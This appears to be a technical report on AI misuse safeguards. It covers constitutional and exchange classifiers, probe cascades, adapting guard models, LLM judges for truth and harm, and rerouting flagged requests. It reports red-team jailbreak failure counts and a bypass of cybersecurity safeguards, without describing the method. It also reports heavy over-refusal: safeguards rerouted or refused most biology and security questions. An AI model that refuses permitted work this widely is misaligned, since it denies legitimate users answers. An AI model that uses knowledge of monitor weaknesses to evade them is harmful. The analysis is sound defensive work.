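In the split design, each classifier received only half of the conversation. The output classifier evaluated an answer without the question that prompted it, and the input classifier evaluated the question before the model had responded.

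Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single *exchange classifier*, which reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it. The figures here come from the preprint and differ in other versions of the paper. Testers whom Anthropic paid to defeat the split design found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, compared with 2 in 226,000 for the exchange classifier, which used about 50% more compute. A failure counted as serious if one method of attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

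The failure rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four serious failures on average, and two or fewer about one time in five by chance. The two systems also guarded different models, which may not have been equally easy to misuse.

Traffic data makes the improvement more credible. In its first week of use, the exchange classifier flagged 0.038% of production traffic, compared with 0.073% for the split design. The drop in failures is therefore probably not due to a stricter threshold, which would normally have increased the flags.

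The result probably shows that a check performs worse when it lacks context, since each of Anthropic's two classifiers read only half of a conversation. This suggests that if a company keeps conduct and correctness checks separate, each should see the whole exchange. The result doesn't support merging the two kinds of check, because both classifiers applied the same conduct policy.

### Cascades

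Running an exchange classifier on all traffic is expensive, so Anthropic put it behind a cheaper check in a cascade. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost of such a system as

total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage

where *f* is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. (They assume that harmful traffic is too rare to affect the bill.)

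The preprint compares four systems:

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the split design | Serious failures per million test queries | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 28% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

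The last design uses roughly 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. Its probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. That would reduce compute about 18-fold if the second stage used as much as the exchange classifier, so a lighter second classifier presumably accounts for the rest of the saving. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

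In a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would finally flag about 500. The company can block the flagged exchanges or, for instance, reroute them to a weaker model.

Anthropic reports that flagged traffic fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the redesign accounts for only part of that drop. The preprint's version of the split design already flagged only 0.073%. The two figures also measure different things. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged during the shadow deployment. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the new false-block rate is at most 0.05%. The redesign's clearest benefit is that it uses less compute.

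No later stage catches what the first-stage probe misses, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that the probe may be easier to fool than the stronger classifier. But Anthropic's test found only one serious failure in 198,000 queries, so the probe doesn't seem to have created an obvious weakness.

### Probes for harm

The probe in Anthropic's first stage works like those that detect invented facts, but it estimates how likely the exchange is to be harmful. By the preprint's estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

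Scores for single tokens are noisy. Anthropic smooths them with a moving average:

averageₜ = α × scoreₜ + (1 − α) × averageₜ₋₁

With α = 0.5, the value Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used, a single score of 1 after a run of zeros raises the average only to 0.5. Four in a row raise it to 0.94. Anthropic's second stage combines the probe's score with the exchange classifier's in a ratio of 55 to 45. The two tend to make different mistakes, so their combined score is more reliable than either alone.

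Harmful requests are harder to detect in long inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained probes only on short inputs, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of the harmful requests, because a short harmful passage barely changed the average. A moving-average probe missed only 2% but wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary long inputs. The selected probe, which takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3% and wrongly flagged 1.2%. An owner who tests a probe only on short chats could miss such a failure.

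Google's cascade has two thresholds. The probe passes requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and leaves the rest to a language model. One version that used Gemini 2.5 Flash for about 8% of requests had a lower error rate than either component alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the language model's cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

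The newest results come from Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI. Their probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in long sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text. The team set both to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. They trained the probe on about a million labelled pieces, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy, so much of the gap may come from training. The test labels also came from the same automated process as the training labels.

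The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, though Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole. The language models also did better than the probe on isolated requests when the test allowed few false flags. A probe therefore seems best suited to monitoring long sessions continuously, with a language model reviewing what it flags.

With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe still reduced the system's output by 0.6% when the probe had its own graphics processor and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model. In the shared setup, the typical wait for the first token also rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

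### Adapting a guard model to a deployer's policy

Few companies can build all this themselves, so many start with a ready-made guard model such as Llama Guard or *HaloGuard 1.0*. The latter is a downloadable prompt classifier that Sangameswaran, Preetham S and Lenin (2026) built on the constitutional approach. Such a model has learned a policy that someone else wrote. Meta cautions that this makes guard models hard to compare, because each does best on tests that match its own policy.

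A deployer can retrain the guard model, but this takes computing power and may damage behaviour that already works. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) leaves the guard model unchanged and estimates when its verdict is wrong under the deployer's policy. The deployer, or a language model applying the written policy, first labels a set of exchanges. The method then trains two small probes on the guard model's activations, one to estimate whether a "safe" verdict is correct and the other to do the same for an "unsafe" verdict. The system reverses any verdict whose estimated probability of being correct is below one half.

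Two probes work better than one because wrongly judging an output "safe" causes a miss, while wrongly judging it "unsafe" causes a false block. Using two probes improved agreement with the policy in all 60 paired comparisons.

Sandoval and Topcu tested three guard models on two public datasets:

| Dataset and guard model | Verdicts that match the policy, before → after | Earlier misses now caught | False blocks, before → after |
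|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF: Llama Guard 3 | 86% → 93% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: WildGuard | 91% → 93% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: Beaver | 79% → 92% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| WildGuardMix: Llama Guard 3 | 92% → 94% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix: WildGuard | 93% → 95% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix: Beaver | 90% → 93% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Overall agreement rose in every case, but false blocks rose in three cases and fell in three. For Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, false blocks rose almost fivefold. An owner who looked only at overall agreement could approve a change that many users would notice.

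The method can also add a rule. Sandoval and Topcu's policy forbids a chatbot from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not learned this rule, and on PKU-SafeRLHF the share of violations they caught was about 12 percentage points lower for this rule than for the rules they had learned. The correction reduced the gap to at most 1.8 points, but a larger gap remained on the other dataset.

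The policy labels came from a language model, GPT-5-Nano. When Sandoval and Topcu compared the corrected verdicts with human labels instead, agreement improved in only four of the six cases. A deployer should therefore have people review a sample of the labels before training on them.

The same probes can also detect changes in traffic. In simulations, Sandoval and Topcu gradually mixed in a category of harm that the probes had not seen. The monitor raised an alarm every time, typically when the new category made up about 11.5% of traffic. After an alarm, the deployer labels new examples and retrains the probes, which repaired 79 of 100 cases with a median of 600 labels.

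The alarm may come too late for rare harms, because a new kind of weapons request might never reach 1% of a chatbot's traffic. The method also needs access to the guard model's activations, and the tests covered only single exchanges in English.

### When the policy depends on facts

None of these classifiers checks whether an answer is true. Anthropic's weapons policy restricts conversations by subject, so an incorrect recipe for a nerve agent violates it just as a correct one does. The classifier can therefore work without a source to compare the recipe with.

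The approach breaks down for a rule such as Llama Guard's ban on false voting information, which a classifier can't apply without current facts.

Adapting the guard model would not solve this. Sandoval and Topcu point out that their probes use what the guard model has already computed and recover no new information about the exchange.

A better approach is to define the category by subject, so that it covers any answer that states when, where or how to vote. A classifier can detect such an answer from the conversation alone and pass it to a correctness check that uses current official sources. For defamation, the classifier could similarly flag damaging claims about living people, and a correctness check could compare them with the evidence.

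The voter who asks about Michigan would then get a checked date whether or not the model's first answer was right. The company would have to pay for a correctness check on every voting answer, but these answers are probably a small share of its traffic. The classifier must escalate them rather than block them, because most of the voting answers in Gardner's analysis had no factual errors.

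## Using one model or separate models as the judge

A company can use LLM judges for both checks in three ways. In a *joint call*, one model reads the answer once and returns both verdicts. With *separate calls*, the same model reads the answer twice, each time with instructions for one check. With *separate models*, a different model runs each check.

For the Michigan voter's question, a joint call would need the conversation, the official election page and the conduct policy in one prompt. Separate calls to the same model could use the same material, but the model would reach each verdict without seeing the other. With separate models, the company could pair a trained groundedness verifier with a guard model.

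Scoring truth and harm in separate calls can reduce any halo effect between the two scores, but it can't remove the model's biases or fill gaps in its knowledge, because the same model makes both calls. A second model can help with those biases and gaps, but only if it doesn't share them.

### Scoring several criteria in one call

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared joint and separate calls on answers to questions about images. Its benchmark has 425 prompts with two answers each. Human annotators compared the answers on one criterion at a time, such as completeness or factual accuracy. On 315 of the prompts, they preferred one answer on some criteria and the other answer on others.

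Four models then judged the same answers, first with one criterion per call and then with all the criteria in a joint call. The joint prompt included an instruction not to let the judgment on one criterion influence another. In the table, a judge "notices" a conflict if it picks different winners for at least one pair of criteria on which the annotators also picked different winners. It judges a conflict correctly if it picks the right winner on both criteria.

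| Judge and type of task (separate calls → joint call) | Accuracy per criterion | Conflicts noticed | Conflicts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, open-ended | 70% → 65% | 66% → 39% | 45% → 26% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 70% → 63% | 84% → 59% | 55% → 35% |
| GPT-5, open-ended | 69% → 70% | 63% → 61% | 39% → 44% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 77% → 80% | 79% → 83% | 57% → 62% |
| o4-mini, open-ended | 70% → 69% | 65% → 59% | 43% → 40% |
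| o4-mini, reasoning | 81% → 76% | 83% → 77% | 66% → 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, open-ended | 64% → 67% | 67% → 63% | 38% → 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 73% → 71% | 76% → 57% | 52% → 40% |

The judges detected fewer conflicts in the joint call in seven of the eight comparisons. GPT-4o's accuracy fell the most, while GPT-5's rose slightly. Xiong and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the fact that language models generate each verdict based on the text before it, including the earlier verdicts.

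In one example, a user asks for a man's age as a single decade, along with his hair colour and style. The first answer gives one decade but invents a detail about "period attire". The second answer says "late 30s to early 40s" and invents nothing. In separate calls, o4-mini preferred the first answer for completeness and the second for factual accuracy, as the annotators did. In the joint call, it preferred the first for both and counted the second answer's wide age range as a factual error.

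The same kind of conflict arises in a company's pipeline whenever a true answer breaks a rule. For example, a working nerve-agent recipe should pass the truth check and fail the harm check, so a judge that returns the same verdict for both gets one of them wrong.

The effect is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, because Xiong and colleagues selected prompts with conflicts. Their criteria also concern answer quality rather than harm. They used only 126 reasoning prompts, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

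*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that judges' style scores tracked their overall verdicts, while their safety scores barely varied. Scores that vary so little have little influence on a ranking, so a well-written but unsafe answer could still rank above a safer one.

### Measuring the halo effect

High scores on two criteria don't prove that a judge has a halo effect, because the answer may be good on both. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) separated the two explanations with a pre-registered audit of essay scoring by 12 judges.

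The method first predicts each score with a statistical model:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here *P*ₖ is the probability that the judge gives score level *k*. It depends on the essay's quality (θ), the judge's severity (α), the difficulty of the criterion (δ), the scoring round (ρ) and the step up to level *k* (τₖ). Residuals are the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If a judge scores an essay unexpectedly high on both grammar and argument, both residuals are high. The halo score is the average correlation between residuals for different criteria.

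Sunkavalli then had six of the cheaper judges score 125 Portuguese essays on five criteria. The median halo score was 0.31 when the judge scored all the criteria in one call and 0.16 when it scored each in its own call. Separate calls lowered the halo score for five of the six judges. This test was not part of the pre-registered plan, so it is weaker evidence than the main audit. The judges returned only numbers, and a judge that explains its reasoning first might behave differently.

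Halo scores depend heavily on calibration, the set of scores used to fit the statistical model. Sunkavalli's pre-registered comparison suggested that LLM judges had more halo than trained human raters, with an average of 0.26 against 0.15. But it compared judges on Portuguese essays with humans on English ones. When Sunkavalli scored both groups on the same English essays and fitted one model to all the scores, the result reversed:

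| English essay set | Median LLM judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The same human raters had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when the calibration included only humans. Sunkavalli therefore leaves open whether LLM judges or humans show more halo. An auditor can compare halo figures from two vendors only if both come from the same answers and the same calibration.

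The test of separate calls avoids part of this problem because it used the same essays and judges throughout. But verdicts with a lower halo score aren't necessarily more accurate.

### Accuracy and cost of separate calls

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured accuracy directly and found little overall difference between joint and separate calls. The study used 5,003 pairs, each with a text and one criterion for judging it. The pairs came from nine human-labelled sets, or panels, including chemistry answers, chatbots' health advice, learners' essays and general assistant replies. Three recent low-cost models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged every pair both ways.

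Three judges and nine panels give 27 comparisons. Accuracy clearly differed in four of them. In 16, the two arrangements were equivalent to within five percentage points, and the other seven were inconclusive. The four clear differences went both ways:

| Judge and panel | Change in accuracy with a joint call |
|---|---|
| Gemini, learners' essays | +6.1 points |
| Luna, learners' essays | +5.9 points |
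| Gemini, assistant replies | −4.5 points |
| Luna, long answers to general questions | −5.3 points |

Only the two gains remained significant after the main correction for 27 comparisons, and they may not reflect better judgment. Luna got only 14% of the essay scores right with separate calls, partly because it scored essays an average of 1.28 levels below the human raters. The joint call reduced that gap to 1.05 levels, so some of the gain may come from more lenient scoring.

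The average also doesn't show that Luna became less accurate on one criterion. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. A company that combines its two checks into one call should therefore measure each check's accuracy separately.

Without the learners' essays, joint calls changed accuracy by −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero. On the health advice, no judge's accuracy changed by more than about half a point.

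Individual verdicts changed much more than the averages. Switching from separate calls to a joint call changed Luna's verdict on 24% of the pairs, Gemini's on 12% and DeepSeek's on 23%. Much of this was random variation, since repeating an identical joint call on a sample changed 14%, 7% and 12% of the verdicts, but the arrangement made a measurable difference beyond that. So a company could switch arrangements, see the same overall accuracy, and block a somewhat different set of answers.

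These results are less favourable to separate calls than those in *Multi-Crit*, possibly because the models are newer or because Rao and Callison-Burch didn't select for conflicts. Their judges also scored one text at a time, while those in *Multi-Crit* chose between two answers. Their larger study gives the better estimate for ordinary material, but *Multi-Crit* is more informative about answers that should pass one check and fail the other.

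Across the nine panels, separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests as joint calls but cost 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. The cost rises less than the number of requests because most of it comes from the text that a judge generates, and the judge has to reason about every criterion either way. Providers also charge less for a prompt opening that many requests share.

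The health panel is the closest to a pipeline with two checks, because it averaged two criteria per reply. On that panel, separate calls cost 1.35 times as much as joint calls with Luna and 1.33 times as much with Gemini. Paying about a third more to protect against the losses seen with GPT-4o in joint calls seems worthwhile, unless a company's own tests show no such loss.

The company may be able to reduce the extra cost by putting the conversation first and the criterion last in each request, which should let the provider reuse more of its processing. Each of Rao and Callison-Burch's requests gave the criterion before the text, so the provider couldn't reuse its processing of the text for the next criterion.

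A classifier can also judge several criteria in one request. It doesn't write out its verdicts, so later verdicts can't be based on earlier written ones. Jev, a low-cost verifier, returns a probability for every permitted answer to each question. It judged all nine panels for $0.06, compared with $1.84 to $20.59 for the LLM judges that used separate calls. Its accuracy clearly differed from theirs in eight of 27 comparisons, and it was more accurate in four of those. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test whether questions in the same Jev request affect each other's answers.

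### Whether different models make different mistakes

A second model is most useful as a backup when it catches the first one's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this using the 12 errors Jev was most confident about on each of the seven panels with graded scales. Three LLM judges each gave verdicts on these 84 pairs, and 242 of the 252 verdicts (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

If the errors were independent, the expected figure would be 50.3%. That baseline is high because some wrong answers are common. For example, two judges that usually score essays too low will often give the same wrong score. For each error, Rao and Callison-Burch therefore calculated how often the LLM judge gave that wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and correct score.

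The result barely depended on how the LLM judges received the criteria. In joint calls, they repeated 96.8% of Jev's confident errors. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated 94.8%. The pattern was weaker for a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, at 86.5% against an expected 47.9%.

The 96.0% figure applies only to the most confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the LLM judges repeated the wrong answer more often than expected on every graded panel, by 9 to 34 percentage points. Some of the errors may also be reasonable judgments, since 62 of the 72 confident errors on panels with several human raters involved texts on which the raters disagreed.

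A company shouldn't assume that a second vendor's model provides an independent judgment. The median verdict of several judges was never reliably more accurate than the best single judge. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a low-cost LLM judge raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the test data to choose the threshold.

All of these figures are for two models judging the *same* criterion. They don't measure how often an answer that wrongly passes a correctness check also wrongly passes a conduct check, which is needed to calculate how many bad answers pass both.

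### Choosing a model for each check

Companies may still benefit from separate models because a model that is good at one check may be worse at the other. In *Multi-Crit*'s open-ended tasks, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of factual errors, at 76%, but only 59% accurate on creativity and expressiveness. GPT-4o was less accurate than GPT-5 on factual errors, at 66%, but more accurate on expressiveness, at 76%.

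Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten models as judges of accuracy and toxicity. For accuracy, the models judged 600 answers to very difficult exam questions, given the verified answers. For toxicity, they rated 521 sentences, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ratings on a scale of 1 to 7. The choice of model affected the results more than the prompt or the rating scale did, and no model was consistently the best.

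The accuracy judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but they made different kinds of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56 percentage points, and more detailed prompts lowered it by 29. Two equally accurate judges can therefore differ widely in how many wrong answers they accept and how many correct ones they block.

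The 96.5% figure would be too optimistic for most correctness checks, because comparing an output with a verified answer is much easier than finding the evidence. The researchers also used the judges' own verdict as the correct label whenever at least 90% of the judge designs agreed, which would hide errors that most of them shared.

Toxicity ratings were less consistent than ratings of positive or negative sentiment. The average error per sentence exceeded half a point in 83% of the judge designs for toxicity, compared with 3% for sentiment. Human raters also disagreed more about toxicity. Detailed prompts with scored examples reduced the judges' average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points.

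Using one model for both checks also means a model update affects both at once. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that grading severity changed in every pair. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered essay scores by an average of 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If a company kept its thresholds the same, such a shift could increase false blocks in both checks on the same day.

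The company can detect these shifts by keeping a fixed set of answers for each check and scoring them again after every update. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

A company can also lose access to a judge. During the audit, a provider withdrew Sunkavalli's access to one of the 12 judges. A company that used one model for both checks would lose both this way unless it had a replacement ready.

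### IBM's Granite Guardian

Granite Guardian uses one model for both checks, with a separate call for each criterion. According to IBM's documentation, the developer names a criterion, such as harm or groundedness, and supplies source documents if the call is for groundedness. The model returns "yes" if it detects the problem and "no" if it doesn't, and it can write out its reasoning before the verdict.

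In one example, the source gives July 16, 1964 as the date Jonas Mekas first showed Andy Warhol's film *Eat*, and December 24, 1922 as Mekas's date of birth. The answer gives his date of birth as the date of the first showing. Granite Guardian returns "yes" for a groundedness problem, and its reasoning identifies the date error. Checking the same answer for harm would require neither the source nor that reasoning.

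The truth and harm checks can share a model and still each have their own evidence and owner. The developer can also ask the model about failures that fit neither check well, such as an invented tool call or an evasive reply that gives no sufficient reason. Developers can write custom criteria too, though IBM says these require testing.

Results from one benchmark suggest that a model trained to check for both truth and harm need not be poor at detecting harm. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports results from GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets assembled by researchers at the European Commission. The top four Granite Guardian models, from versions 3.0 to 3.2, scored 85% or 86%, while guard models from Nvidia and Meta scored between 76% and 82%. The companies used different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of combining the tasks.

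The evidence on groundedness is less specific. IBM says Granite Guardian was among the top three models on LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard for groundedness checkers, as of October 2025. IBM Research says the Granite Guardian models can match specialised hallucination detectors. Neither statement includes a rate of misses or false blocks.

A company may still choose separate models for speed. IBM recommends the main Granite Guardian models for uses with moderate speed requirements, such as monitoring and spot checks. For faster filtering, it offers a model with 38 million parameters that detects only hate, abuse and profanity. A company that needs a fast conduct check could run the small model on every answer and use a larger one only to check groundedness.

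### Disagreement about conduct

Models differ in their verdicts on harm partly because they apply different standards. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, and on 56 requests about violence and other overt harms. Gemma 3 27B classified 13% of the first group as safe, while Llama 3.3 70B classified 81% as safe. Every LLM judge classified fewer than 10% of the second group as safe.

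The judges also answered six yes-or-no questions about each of the chatbot's replies, all in one prompt, covering refusal, safety, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the replies in the first group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges were much more permissive.

Separate calls wouldn't settle that disagreement. The prompt requested a safety judgment but didn't specify whether financial advice from a chatbot is acceptable, so that decision was left to each model. A company has to set that rule in its written policy, then test whether the judge follows it.

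Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the requests and replies from English into five languages and checked whether each judge kept the same verdict. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For safety verdicts on regulated advice, Command-A had 98.7% agreement but an alpha of only 0.09, because it gave almost every reply the same verdict. Its high agreement is therefore weak evidence that it would recognise an unsafe reply. Alpha for safety ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 among the five judges for which it was defined. On overt harms, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 across all six judges.

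Tone can affect a judge's verdicts on conduct as well as accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that restyling a reply without changing its substance reversed some judges' verdicts but barely affected others.

Even before any restyling, all eight judges in that study agreed on only 55.5% of the replies. One judge was a simple keyword filter, so this figure understates agreement among the language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, for example, agreed on 94%.

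### A direct test for truth and harm

None of these experiments compared checking the same answers for correctness and conduct in one call with checking them in separate calls. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested judges of both accuracy and toxicity, but used different material for each. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked several conduct questions together but did not ask whether the reply was true.

A company can run the missing comparison on its own answers. People first label each answer for truth, using current evidence, and for harm, using the written policy. The same model then judges truth and harm together in one call and separately in two calls. Both arrangements need the same evidence, policy and conversation, because otherwise a difference in context could look like a halo effect. Repeating each arrangement shows how many verdicts change by chance.

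The sample should contain many true answers that break a rule and many false answers that don't. Such cases are rare in ordinary traffic, so the company will probably have to write some. It should report each check's misses and false blocks separately for each group, because an overall average could hide a joint judge's tendency to mark accurate but dangerous answers as safe.

The number of labelled answers a team needs to compare the arrangements depends on how often their verdicts differ. If they differ on 20% of answers, roughly the rate for Luna and DeepSeek, the team needs about 600 labelled answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy. It needs that many in each group for which it wants a separate result.

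## Combining the two verdicts

However a company arranges its judges, it gets two verdicts on each answer and needs a rule for acting on them. The simplest rule blocks every answer that either check flags. That rule treats a wrong date for a local bridge the same as a recipe for a nerve agent, and it can withhold many good answers.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 answers. Of these, 30,000 contain a factual error and 1,000 are harmful, including 200 that are both, such as wrong registration deadlines. The correctness check wrongly flags 5% of the accurate answers. The conduct check wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, a rate similar to the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers flagged. Each check catches 80% of the answers it should. All these figures are invented, and they produce the following flags:

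| Kind of answer | Number | Correctness flags | Conduct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and harmless | 969,200 | 48,460 | 485 |
| False and harmless | 29,800 | 23,840 | 15 |
| True and harmful | 800 | 40 | 640 |
| False and harmful | 200 | 160 | 160 |

The correctness check flags 72,500 answers, and 48,500 of those flags are wrong. The conduct check flags 1,300, of which 500 are wrong.

The two checks need different thresholds. If the conduct check wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers, it would stop about 50,000 of them to catch 800 harmful ones. If the correctness check could wrongly flag only 0.05% of accurate answers, or 485 of them, it would probably miss most of the errors with current verifiers.

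The two verdicts also need different actions. A company can probably accept blocking 1,300 answers in a million. Blocking everything the correctness check flags would withhold 7% of all answers, and two-thirds of those would be accurate.

The total number of blocked answers is almost useless for monitoring the conduct check. If that check failed and flagged nothing, the total would fall by only about 1.5%. A dashboard should therefore show each check's flags separately.

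Other ways of merging the verdicts are worse. If the pipeline blocked an answer only when both checks flagged it, it would stop only about 32 of the 800 true and harmful answers, because the correctness check rarely flags true answers. Averaging the scores can also let harmful answers through. An accurate nerve-agent recipe might score 0.98 for truth and 0.10 for conduct, which averages 0.54 and passes a threshold of 0.5. The pipeline should keep both verdicts and assign an action to each combination.

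### Answers that both checks miss

Only the 200 false and harmful answers give both checks something to catch. If each check misses 20% of them and the misses are independent, 8 answers get past both (200 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the checks miss exactly the same answers, 40 get past. For anything in between, the share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the misses. With two miss rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, 24 answers get past both checks.

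Both checks can miss problems in the same output because they rely on the same outdated election page, or because language models tend to make similar mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch measured this overlap between judges of the same criterion, so a company has to measure it for its own truth and harm checks.

Even complete independence between the two checks would help only a little here. The conduct check alone misses 200 of the 1,000 harmful answers, and 160 of those are true. The correctness check would flag 32 of the 40 false ones, plus a few true ones by mistake.

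To catch more harmful answers, a company would do better to add another conduct check that makes different mistakes. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic added in June 2026. After each answer, the system prompts Claude to assess the conversation and record whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. The assessment uses little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation.

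On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, and a check that agreed perfectly would find nothing new. Zhang and colleagues report better evidence of its value: it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Because the assessment comes after the answer, it can't stop that answer from reaching the user. At 1% false positives, it would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations in a million, which is tolerable for ranking cases for review but far too many to block.

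### What to do after a flag

| Action | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Answers that would be harmful even if accurate | The user gets no answer |
| Correct | Errors, including those that cause the harm | The source may be wrong, and the new text needs checking |
| Add a warning | Claims that the check could not confirm | The user may act on the claim anyway |
| Ask a human | A small number of serious or unclear cases | Slow and expensive |
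| Send to another model | Requests that a less capable model can answer safely | The answer may be worse |

If a person takes two minutes to review each flag, the 1,300 conduct flags in the invented example would take about 43 hours and the 72,500 correctness flags about 2,400 hours. A company could limit human review of correctness flags to subjects where an error does real damage, such as voting or drug doses.

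Warnings have a similar problem. About two-thirds of the warned answers in the example would be accurate, so users might learn to ignore the warnings. A warning that names the doubtful claim and links to the state election office is more useful than a general notice that AI makes mistakes, but it doesn't make a working weapons recipe less dangerous.

The action also affects where the threshold should be. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is bad, *h* the harm that acting on a bad answer prevents, and *c* the cost of acting on an acceptable one. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means

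*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

Suppose a company gains 1,000 units by preventing the harm and loses 10 by blocking an acceptable answer. It should then block any answer with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. If sending the request to another model also prevented the harm but lost only 1 unit, the threshold would drop to about 0.1%. The company can therefore accept more false flags when the action is milder, provided that the check's probabilities are realistic.

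### Rerouting in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used this approach when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which is training a competing model on another model's answers. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The company had tuned them conservatively and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests.

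Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The company set the classifiers to trigger even on requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The margin grew after Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. A new classifier blocked their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

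The rate can be much higher for some users even when the average is under 5%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, recorded rerouting on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that another tester, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist could have had almost every work question rerouted while most other users never saw a notice.

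Rerouting preserved much of the model's usefulness on science questions. Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, when Opus answered the refused questions, and at 56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Blocking those requests outright would have denied users correct answers to more than a third of the questions.

Harder tasks showed a larger loss of quality. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores for the September version both with and without the tasks on which a fallback model helped. The two scores make it possible to work out how often each group of tasks succeeded:

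| Test | Solved without fallback | Solved with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, work in a computer's command line | 211 of 244 (86%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| SRE Bench, keeping online services running | 28 of 67 (42%) | 32 of 195 (16%) |

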